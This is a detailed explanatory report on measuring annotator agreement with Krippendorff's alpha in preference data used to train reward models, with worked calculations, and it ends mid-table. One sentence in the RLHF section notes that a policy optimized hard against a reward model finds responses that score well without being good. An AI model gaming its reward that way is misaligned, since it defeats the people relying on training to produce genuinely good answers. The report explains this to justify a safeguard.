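# Krippendorff's alpha and annotator disagreement in reward-model training

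## How human comparisons become a reward model, and what a majority vote discards

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those people are likely to prefer. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and fit the model to their answers. They then use the model's scores to train the AI system. People who judge the same pair often disagree, and developers usually settle the disagreement by majority vote and discard the dissenting votes. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from the social sciences, measures how much people agree when they label the same items, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers use it to decide whether to trust the labels. A separate, more recent body of work treats the disagreement itself as worth learning from, and the two approaches sometimes conflict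 when applied to reward-model data.

### The training pipeline

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text, which is not enough to make it an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that follows a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually comes next in its training data. Developers first correct this by training the model to imitate answers that people have written. Imitation has limits, partly because good answers are hard to write. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. No one can write down a formula for a good answer either, so developers collect people's choices between answers and fit a formula to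 them. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that showed the better behaviour. One neural network learned to predict their picks, and a second learned to act in ways the first scored highly. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

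Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model learned from these comparisons. In the last step, the policy, the model that writes the responses, answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from its starting point, because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against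 it will find responses that score well without being good. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Reward no longer comes only from human choices. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes two substitutes. With AI feedback, a language model compares responses, guided by written principles. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). But many requests have no checkable answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity no program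 can confirm.

The best public evidence that preference data still matters comes from the chip company NVIDIA, which documents its open models in unusual detail. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a teacher model for chat mainly by RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about it. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

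### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model of the standard kind is a language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single number, the score. To get from two scores to a predicted choice, developers mostly rely on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.405 gives 60%, because exp(−0.405) is about 0.667 and 1/1.667 is 0.6. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because only the gap matters.

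Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, and the usual one is the log-loss:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the model scores A 0.405 higher than B, which means it predicts a 60% chance that an annotator will choose A. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.4, or 0.92, if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. For a single comparison considered alone, if every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. If three labels in five favour A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.405, where the model predicts 60%.

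That 60% could describe one person who wavers and would pick A six times in ten, or ten people with firm opinions, six of whom would pick A every time. The formula fits both cases, and you can't tell from a fitted score which one produced it. Christiano and colleagues leaned at least partly towards the first reading. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, reasoning that people make some errors however obvious the choice. They also let annotators mark two clips as equally good and counted that answer in the loss as half a vote for each, so the loss has been able to represent a divided label since 2017.

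Some newer reward models drop the Bradley-Terry form. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that produces its verdict as text, and cites evidence that such models generalise better. This model still learns from human labels. NVIDIA trained it partly on the HelpSteer3 data of Wang and colleagues, and rewarded it for matching what the report calls the "ground-truth" preference ranking. Where annotators disagreed, that ranking depends on how the data team combined their votes.

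### Five votes and one label

A majority label replaces all the votes on a comparison with the most common one. If all five annotators prefer response A in one comparison, and three prefer A and two prefer B in another, the majority label is "A" for both. The vote share, or soft label, is the fraction of annotators who prefer a given response. The last column below gives the score gap at which the Bradley-Terry model would predict that share.

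| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Vote share for A | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | A | 1.0 | none (grows without limit) |
| 4 to 1 | A | 0.8 | 1.386 |
| 3 to 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.405 |

After the majority vote, the three rows become the same training example. If one more annotator had chosen B in the last row, its label would have been reversed, but a reward model trained only on majority labels can't learn this.

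Divided votes are common. Using the individual annotations in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators took opposite sides in about 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight. Sometimes there is no majority. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so an expert "majority" depends on the tie-breaking rule for about half the data.

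Many developers never face this problem, because they pay for only one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues did this for most of their data to save money, although their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The practice is still common enough that *ResponseRank* (2025), in an experiment on MultiPref, drew one of the four labels at random to simulate typical RLHF data. Using a single label discards different information than a majority vote does. On the 3-to-2 comparison, an annotator picked at random from the five would choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Over thousands of such comparisons, the minority's view enters the data in roughly the right proportion, but the developer can't tell which comparisons divided people, because a label from a contested comparison looks just like a label from an easy one. With majority voting, the developer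 sees the split but then discards the minority's labels.

Careful data teams often remove more than a majority vote would. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators to rate each HelpSteer3 comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three annotations closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the comparison as too subjective or as a sign that someone had missed something important. Otherwise they averaged the three, rounded to a whole number, and left any resulting zeros out of reward-model training. Under these rules, a 3-to-2 split of −2, −2, −2, +2 and +2 is reduced to the three −2s, and the comparison enters the data as unanimous. With only three annotators, votes of −2, −2 and +2 span four points, so the comparison is dropped.

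Wang and colleagues report high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. They attribute this partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. Zhang and colleagues computed the same statistic on the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations and got 0.389. Filtering cannot explain the whole difference, because the two datasets used different rating forms, but discarding outliers necessarily raises agreement. The 0.89 figure is therefore little guide to how much the annotators agreed before filtering.

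Outsiders usually cannot recover the discarded votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either used one annotator per comparison or released a single consensus label. HelpSteer2's makers first released only average scores and later added the individual annotations.

### Reliability, validity and value pluralism

Whether the two dissenting votes in the 3-to-2 case were worth keeping depends on what caused them, and three terms help distinguish the possible causes.

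Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. If another five annotators, or the same five a month later, would split differently, the label is unreliable. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) uses the word more narrowly to mean an annotator's consistency, regardless of their opinion, so two people who consistently contradict each other would both count as reliable. This report uses the broader meaning, under which their labels would be unreliable.

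Validity is how far the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, annotators who always pick the longer answer will agree with each other, but their labels are not valid if the aim was to find the more accurate answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should settle validity before they consider how to combine votes, since people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for a filter, but it doesn't show whether the remaining annotators were expressing real preferences.

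Validity also depends on whose judgment the labels are supposed to capture. The InstructGPT contractors followed the researchers' instructions and stood in for the researchers' own preferences, a role that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls "extension". Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an annotator. When annotators have this role, a dissenting vote is quite likely a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset intended to capture disagreement. Its 3,603 annotators, in five countries, were told to follow their own opinion and had no external rubric.

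Value pluralism is the state in which people hold different, defensible values, so that no single answer is right for everyone. One MultiPref prompt asks for ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government. One response refuses and the other helps. Two careful people can choose differently because one gives more weight to caution and the other to being useful. Better instructions would not make them agree unless they specified which value to put first. Many divided votes have other causes. Some people like short answers and others like long ones, which is a defensible difference in taste but hardly a conflict of values, and an annotator who clicks the wrong button has no real disagreement with the others.

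### Two traditions

Alpha comes from content analysis, in which people called coders turn newspaper articles, speeches and other texts into data by sorting them into categories. If two coders follow the same written instructions and still sort the texts differently, the results depend on who did the sorting, and a researcher cannot safely rely on them. Alpha measures agreement as one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. People who label data for language technology adopted this practice. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes such coefficients as traditionally among the main checks on whether annotation is reliable, but cautions that the number means different things for different tasks.

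The other tradition comes from language technology, where the usual term is "human label variation", which the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced in 2022. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains that this term avoids the word "disagreement", which suggests that at least one person is wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which 100 people judged whether the sentence "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement that technological advances generally come in waves. Of these, 82 thought it followed, 17 thought the statement left the matter open, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 could reasonably hold that what is generally true of technology need not be true of electronics. Xu and colleagues also argue that developers should preserve such variation as an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model. Others in the field are more selective. *Beyond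 Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, bases its classification on the difference between systematic variation, which a model could learn, and random variation, which is noise.

A content analyst looking at the 3-to-2 vote would want to know whether the instructions were clear and whether five other people would have voted the same way. A researcher of label variation would want to know who the two dissenters were and what they saw in response B. Neither can find this out from the tally, and even the tally is lost when only the majority label is kept. Whether developers should keep every label depends on how much they can learn from alpha about votes like these two, and on whether anyone can tell a dissent based on a person's values from a slip.

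## Computing Krippendorff's alpha on preference comparisons

A single 3-to-2 vote has no alpha. The statistic describes a set of comparisons, and the disagreement expected by chance is what you would see if someone shuffled all the labels in the set and dealt them out again at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

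If annotators always agree, the observed disagreement is zero and alpha is 1. If their labels are unrelated to the comparisons, observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when annotators disagree more than they would by chance, either because they systematically oppose each other or because of random variation in a small sample.

The result also depends on how the labels were collected. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for annotators who follow the same instructions and work separately. The items should be independent of one another and drawn at random from the material being studied. For a pilot, this means drawing test comparisons from the same mix of prompts as the full collection, including prompts that look dull.

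### Six comparisons, worked in full

Four annotators each judge the same six comparisons and pick A or B every time.

| Comparison | Votes for A | Votes for B | A-B pairs | A-B pairs ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10/3 |

The first step is to pair every label with every other label on the same comparison, counting each pair in both directions. Four labels make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. In comparison 3, six of these are A with A, three are A with B, and three are B with A.

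Krippendorff then divides the number of pairs by one less than the number of labels on the comparison, here 3. The twelve pairs therefore count as four, so each comparison's weight equals its number of labels. Without this step, a comparison with ten labels would contribute 90 pairs and far outweigh one with four labels.

Adding up the results over all six comparisons gives what Krippendorff calls a coincidence matrix:

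| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32/3 | 10/3 | 14 |
| B | 10/3 | 20/3 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 24 |

The off-diagonal cells hold the disagreements, so the observed disagreement is their share of the total, (10/3 + 10/3) / 24, or 0.278. Two annotators judging the same comparison therefore disagreed about 28% of the time.

For the expected disagreement, put all 24 labels in a bag and draw two without putting the first one back. The chance of drawing one A and one B is 2 × 14 × 10 / (24 × 23), or 0.507. Alpha is then 1 − 0.278/0.507, which is about 0.45. With only two categories there is a shortcut, where n is the number of labels, n(A) and n(B) are the totals for each side, and o(A,B) is one off-diagonal cell:

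alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × o(A,B) / (n(A) × n(B)) = 1 − 23 × (10/3) / (14 × 10) ≈ 0.45

So the annotators' agreement was 45% of the way from chance to perfect. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), a guide to the software package of that name, shows that alpha can also be interpreted as the share of the total variation in the labels that comes from differences between the items, if the labels are numerical and follow a standard statistical model.

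The calculation doesn't use information about which annotator cast each vote. The lone B vote in comparison 3 and the lone A vote in comparison 5 might come from the same person or from two different people, and alpha would be 0.45 either way. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this an advantage because they want to know whether another set of annotators could have produced the same data.

### Missing labels

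Usually, not every annotator labels every comparison, and dividing by the number of labels minus one accounts for the missing labels. If comparison 3 lost one of its A votes, it would have two A-B pairs divided by 2, and would still add 1 to the off-diagonal cell.

A comparison with only one label has no pairs of labels, so it is excluded from the calculation, including the totals used for expected disagreement. In Krippendorff's example, four coders give 41 labels to twelve items. One item has only one label, so alpha is computed from the other 40 labels and equals 0.743. RLHF developers usually collect one label per comparison to save money, so they can't compute alpha unless they buy extra labels for a subset.

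Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested how missing labels affect alpha by deleting labels at random from simulated data. Even with half the labels deleted, the average estimate was within 1% of the true value. If annotators instead skip the comparisons they find hard, much of the disagreement would go unrecorded, and alpha would be too high.

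### Labels on a scale

Many preference forms ask how much better one response is. On a five-point scale, where 1 means "A is much better", 3 means "about equal" and 5 means "B is much better", a 1 and a 2 are nearly the same opinion, while a 1 and a 5 are opposites. Alpha handles this with a difference function, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. Write d(c,k) for the distance between labels c and k:

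alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ o(c,k) d(c,k)² / Σ n(c) n(k) d(c,k)²

Each sum covers every pair of different labels once. For nominal labels, which have no order, d is always 1, and with two categories the formula reduces to the shortcut above. For ordinal labels, which have an order but no fixed spacing, Krippendorff measures the distance between two ranks by counting the labels between them plus half the labels at each end rank. His example has 9 labels at the first rank, 13 at the second and 10 at the third, so the distance from first to third is 9/2 + 13 + 10/2 = 22.5.

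Take six new comparisons, with two annotators who answer (1,1), (1,2), (2,4), (3,3), (4,5) and (5,5). The five labels occur 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3 times. Because these counts are symmetric, several pairs of labels share a distance:

| Labels | Distance | Distance squared | Times observed | Sum of n(c) × n(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, 3–4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1–2, 4–5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2 | 12 |
| 2–4 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
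| 1–3, 3–5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0 | 12 |
| 1–4, 2–5 | 6.5 | 42.25 | 0 | 12 |
| 1–5 | 9 | 81 | 0 | 9 |

Multiplying the squared distances by the observed counts gives 28.5, and multiplying them by the last column gives 1,650. Ordinal alpha is therefore 1 − 11 × 28.5/1,650, or 0.81. With nominal distances, the same answers give 1 − 11 × 3/57, or 0.42. Hayes and Krippendorff found a similar gap in ratings of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with an ordinal alpha of 0.76 and a nominal alpha of 0.48. Ordinal alpha was higher because most ratings that disagreed were only one step apart.

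Definitions of "ordinal alpha" vary. Hughes's package treats neighbouring ranks as equally spaced, which would give 0.80 here. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) objects that Krippendorff's distances change with the sample and are hard to interpret. He proposes fixed weights, which would give 0.76. Anyone publishing an ordinal alpha needs to name the difference function.

Unlike most rating scales, preference scales switch from favouring one response to favouring the other in the middle. In the table, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are 4 apart, closer than "A much better" and "about equal" at 4.5. On a scale without a midpoint, like the one used for HelpSteer3, the two slight preferences are adjacent. If the reward model will learn only which response won, these distances give too little weight to disagreements about the winner, so it makes sense to calculate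 a second alpha on direction alone. Reducing the example to A, equal and B leaves one disagreement in six and a nominal alpha of 0.76.

### Which response is A?

Categories in content analysis have fixed meanings, but in a preference comparison "A" is only a name for one of the two responses. Swapping the names can change alpha a great deal, even though it doesn't change what people preferred.

When half of all labels say A and half say B, two labels drawn from a large bag differ half the time, so expected disagreement is 0.5 and

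alpha ≈ 2 × raw agreement − 1

Raw agreement of 63% then gives an alpha of about 0.26. If one side gets more of the votes, expected disagreement falls, and the same raw agreement gives a lower alpha. Krippendorff's smallest example has two observers who agree on six items out of ten, using one category 14 times and the other 6 times. Alpha is 0.095. Had they used each category ten times, it would have been 0.24. The effect grows quickly, as these figures for a large dataset with 80% raw agreement show:

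| Share of labels for A | Agreement expected by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an extreme case in which two raters sort 125 people into "plus" and "minus". Both say plus for 118 people, and they split on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet alpha would be about −0.02.

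If these were 125 comparisons and "plus" meant preferring a newer model's response to an older one's, swapping the names of the two responses in a random half of the comparisons would raise alpha to about 0.89 without changing anyone's vote. The original alpha of −0.02 means that the annotators did not agree on which comparisons were exceptions to the newer model's superiority (they never agreed on a single one), whereas 0.89 means that they usually preferred the same response. A reward model has to predict which response people prefer, regardless of which one is called A, so 0.89 is the relevant figure for reward-model data.

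A developer can get it by assigning the names at random in each comparison. A tidier method is to make the table symmetric by averaging it with a copy in which A and B are swapped throughout, which gives each side half the labels. In the six-comparison example, the totals become 12 and 12, and alpha is 1 − 23 × (10/3)/144, or 0.47. On a five-point scale, the copy must also swap 1 with 5 and 2 with 4.

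Making the table symmetric does not correct for the order in which responses appear on the screen. Annotators who always click the response on the left will all choose the same response if they see each comparison in the same order, so alpha will be 1. If the software instead shuffles the order separately for each annotator and records which response they chose, their labels will be random and alpha will be near 0.

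### Ties

If annotators can call a comparison a tie, the analyst has to decide how to count ties. For example, suppose two annotators label each of 100 comparisons. Both choose A in 30, both choose B in 30, and both call a tie in 10. In another 10, one chooses A and the other calls a tie, and in 10 more, one chooses B and the other calls a tie. In the last 10, one chooses A and the other chooses B.

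| How ties enter the calculation | Alpha |
|---|---|
| As a third category with no order | 0.53 |
| As the midpoint between A and B, with ordinal distance | 0.63 |
| As missing labels | 0.72 |
| As a coin toss between A and B, on average | 0.50 |

Making the tie a third category treats "A" against "equal" as being as serious a disagreement as "A" against "B", which is hard to defend. Coding the tie as the midpoint fits the meaning of "equal" and is the better default. Treating ties as missing measures only whether people agree when they both have a preference. That is also worth knowing, but here it leaves out 30 of the 100 comparisons, so the tie rate should be reported with the result. The last row shows the result when the form has no tie option and people who see no difference pick a side at random.

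"I cannot judge this" belongs with the missing labels because, unlike "these are equally good", it doesn't fall between preferring A and preferring B.

### Other agreement coefficients

The choice of coefficient hardly matters when there are two options, annotators choose each about equally often, and no labels are missing. The common coefficients all compare raw agreement with an estimate of chance agreement, which in this case is about one half. Gwet (2008) shows that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, an older statistic that alpha closely matches for two annotators, then both equal twice the raw agreement minus one. The coefficients diverge when annotators choose one option much more often than the other or when labels are missing.

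Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each one chooses each label. Suppose A is always the more cautious response. In 100 comparisons, both annotators choose A in 30 and B in 30, and in the other 40 the first chooses A and the second chooses B. They agree 60% of the time. The first annotator chooses A 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the chance agreement used for kappa is 42%, and kappa is 0.31. Alpha is calculated from their pooled labels, which give a chance agreement of about 50% and an alpha of 0.20. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa is higher when annotators disagree systematically, and they are right if the aim is to find out whether the data depend on who did the labelling. Assigning the names A and B to the responses at random removes the difference between kappa and alpha, because each annotator then chooses A about half the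 time.

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two annotators. It gives 0.43 for the six comparisons, against alpha's 0.45, because its chance calculation draws the two labels with replacement. In Zapf and colleagues' larger simulated datasets, the difference was negligible when every item had all its labels. But the standard form of Fleiss's kappa has to discard every item with a missing label. With half the labels missing, its estimate was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios.

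Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 for lopsided data. He argues that agreement happens by chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and that a lopsided result suggests little guessing. AC1's estimate of chance agreement therefore falls as the skew grows, while alpha's rises. On the 125 cases above, AC1 is 0.94. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, respond with a case in which two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items. That is the lowest agreement possible with those totals, and lower than would be expected if they rated independently. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

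Their objection is strong when the categories have fixed meanings but weaker for comparisons, because two people who each prefer the newer model's response nine times in ten do share a preference. Even so, a symmetric table shows that shared preference directly, without any assumption about who was guessing.

### How precise is the estimate?

Six comparisons are far too few to estimate alpha reliably. Leaving out only comparison 6, where all four annotators chose B, lowers alpha from 0.45 to 0.25, and leaving out only comparison 4, where they split evenly, raises it to 0.60. Hughes (2021) found that removing one disputed item from Krippendorff's twelve-item example raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

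The usual way to compute a confidence interval for alpha is the bootstrap. Each bootstrap sample consists of N comparisons drawn at random with replacement from the original N, with all the labels on each comparison kept together. One sample from the six-comparison example might contain comparisons 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives an alpha of 0.30. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the alphas from a thousand or more samples.

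The program that Hayes and Krippendorff distributed computes confidence intervals for alpha by resampling individual pairs of labels, as if pairs from the same item were unrelated. Krippendorff's procedure also keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues simulated that procedure with 100 items and found that its "95%" intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Hayes and Krippendorff's interval for their newspaper data, 0.71 to 0.81 from 40 articles, is therefore probably too narrow.

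Hughes's 2021 package resampled whole items but also held the expected disagreement fixed. In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) instead recalculated it for each resample, because expected and observed disagreement both vary from sample to sample. This made the intervals much better, though they were still too narrow in simulations with 16 items or fewer. For small samples he recommends a jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty by leaving out one item at a time. The basic jackknife formula gives the six-comparison example a standard error of about 0.28, or a rough interval from −0.1 to 1. With 200 items, Zapf and colleagues found that resampling whole items and recalculating everything gave intervals that contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time.

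Preference data often violate the assumption that items are independent. Comparisons taken from a single ranking, as in the InstructGPT data, share responses, so a bootstrap that treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the alpha estimate. Resampling whole prompts instead corrects this.

Annotators are a sample, just as items are. Gwet (2015) calculated an interval for alpha on Krippendorff's twelve items of 0.42 to 1.00 when only the items could vary, and 0.31 to 1.00 when the annotators could vary as well. A developer who will hire different annotators for the main collection needs the wider interval.

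When two alphas come from the same comparisons, each round should draw the same items for both, so that an unusually easy or hard draw affects them equally. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used 300 such paired draws to test whether a language model could replace one annotator without noticeably changing the group's alpha. The model passed on film ratings but failed on political fact-checks.

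## What a low alpha does and does not show

Three published agreement figures for preference data lie between 0.25 and 0.39. A content analyst who got a figure this low would normally tighten the instructions and try again, or drop the variable as unreliable. Whether a reward-model developer should do the same depends on where the content analysts' standard came from and why alpha is low.

### The thresholds and their setting

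Krippendorff's thresholds are 0.80 for ordinary use and 0.667 where tentative conclusions are acceptable. He called 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" in his 2004 textbook, as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*. When annotators choose each of two options half the time, these thresholds correspond to raw agreement of 90% and about 83%.

The higher threshold began as an observation about correlations. Content analysts often code two variables by hand, such as the tone of an article and the prominence it gives a candidate, and test whether they are related. Coding errors make the relationship harder to detect. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. His argument assumed that the disagreement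 was random, because errors that follow a pattern can create a correlation that isn't there. He therefore advised analysts to look for patterns in the disagreement. Reidsma and Carletta write that computational linguists adopted the threshold but rarely looked for these patterns.

The thresholds also assume a particular kind of task. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff requires not only common instructions and separate work but also coders whose skills are common enough that others could freely replace them. If coders settle hard cases by discussion and consensus, their agreement goes up, but it no longer indicates whether strangers could reproduce the data. He also suggests asking the analyst what each data point meant. If the data are reliable, the answer should be unambiguous. Hayes and Krippendorff call it irrelevant whether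 agreement is better than chance, because data have to come close to perfect agreement before anyone can trust them as reliable.

Preference annotation fits this description when annotators stand in for a developer with a definite policy, as the InstructGPT contractors did. It fits badly when the developer asks annotators for their own opinions, because different annotators can then legitimately give different labels. A low alpha still means that a single label depends heavily on who gave it, but that may be the correct result for a survey of opinions.

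Even in content analysis, the thresholds are not fixed. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) note that Krippendorff accepted different standards for different circumstances, and that some rules of thumb allow a kappa as low as 0.4. They also cite simulations by Geiss in which fairly weak reliability was sometimes enough if the sample was large, as preference datasets usually are.

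### Agreement in published preference data

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, took 1,000 comparisons from a widely used dataset and had three people pick the more helpful response in each. The text was blurry except where the annotator pointed the mouse, which let the researchers record what each person read. Alpha was 0.25, equivalent to two annotators agreeing on roughly 63% of comparisons. The new annotators matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. The dataset's creators had themselves reported 63% agreement with their annotators, so the unusual interface is probably not the main reason for the low figure.

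Zhang and colleagues used a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a large gap between two ratings more heavily than a small one, as alpha does with a difference function.

| Data | Labels per comparison | How annotators answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 3 | Picked one response | alpha 0.25 |
| MultiPref | 4 | Five-point scale with a tie in the middle | weighted kappa 0.268 |
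| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Scored each response from 1 to 5, and the difference gave the preference | weighted kappa 0.389 |

These figures don't rank the datasets by quality, because the forms, the statistics and the comparisons all differ. The HelpSteer2 figure is for the unfiltered annotations.

### What makes alpha low

To work out what alpha measures for two-way choices, we can code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. For each comparison, let mu be the average label that a very large group of annotators would give. If a share p of them prefer A, then mu = 2p − 1, so a 90-to-10 split in favor of A gives 0.8 and an even split gives 0.

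Two annotators drawn at random disagree about a comparison with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals (1 − mu²)/2. Averaging over all the comparisons gives

observed disagreement = (1 − mean of mu²) / 2

For the expected disagreement, the two labels come from anywhere in the dataset. If M is the overall mean label,

expected disagreement = (1 − M²) / 2

Substituting both into the formula for alpha gives

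alpha = 1 − (1 − mean of mu²) / (1 − M²) = variance of mu / (1 − M²)

The numerator is the variation between comparisons, and the denominator is the total variance of the labels, so Hughes's interpretation for numerical labels also holds for two-way choices.

Assigning the names A and B at random makes M zero, and alpha is then simply the average of mu²:

| Split in every comparison | Size of mu | Alpha |
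|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

An alpha of 0.80 therefore requires about 95% of people to prefer the same response in a typical comparison. An alpha of 0.25 could come from a dataset in which every comparison splits people 75 to 25, or from one in which everyone agrees on a quarter of the comparisons and people divide evenly on the rest.

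Alpha therefore falls when the two responses are close in quality, even if the annotators are as careful as before. If annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule and every pair of responses has a score gap of 3, alpha is 0.82. With a gap of 1 it is 0.21, and with a gap of 0.405 it is 0.04. Alpha will be high when a developer compares a weak model's responses with a strong model's, and probably low when both responses come from the same well-trained model. A fall in alpha between collection rounds may only mean that the model now writes fewer bad answers. Including the same small set of comparisons in every round would help separate a change in the annotators from a change in the material.

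The reading data partly support the idea that difficult choices lower agreement. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and more often went back and forth between the two responses. Annotators did not re-read more often when the responses were similar in meaning, though responses can differ in meaning and still be equally good.

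The variance formula overstates alpha if the vote shares from a small panel are treated as the true values of mu. Four people tossing coins will sometimes split 4 to 0 or 3 to 1, so the formula gives 0.25 where the true alpha is 0. For the six comparisons worked through earlier, it gives 0.57 when alpha is 0.45. The standard calculation avoids this error by comparing each label only with other people's labels.

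Alpha measures the reliability of single labels, and an average of many labels can be much more reliable. Hayes and Krippendorff make this distinction when they set aside Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic that suits averaged judgments. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k labels is k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha). If alpha is 0.25, averaging twelve labels per comparison gives a reliability of 0.80.

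### One dissenter or scattered slips

Suppose five annotators judge five comparisons, and every vote is 4 to 1. Mia might cast all the dissenting votes:

| Comparison | Ida | Jon | Kim | Lee | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | **B** |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | **A** |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | **B** |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | **A** |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | **B** |

Or each annotator might dissent once:

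| Comparison | Ida | Jon | Kim | Lee | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **B** | A | A | A | A |
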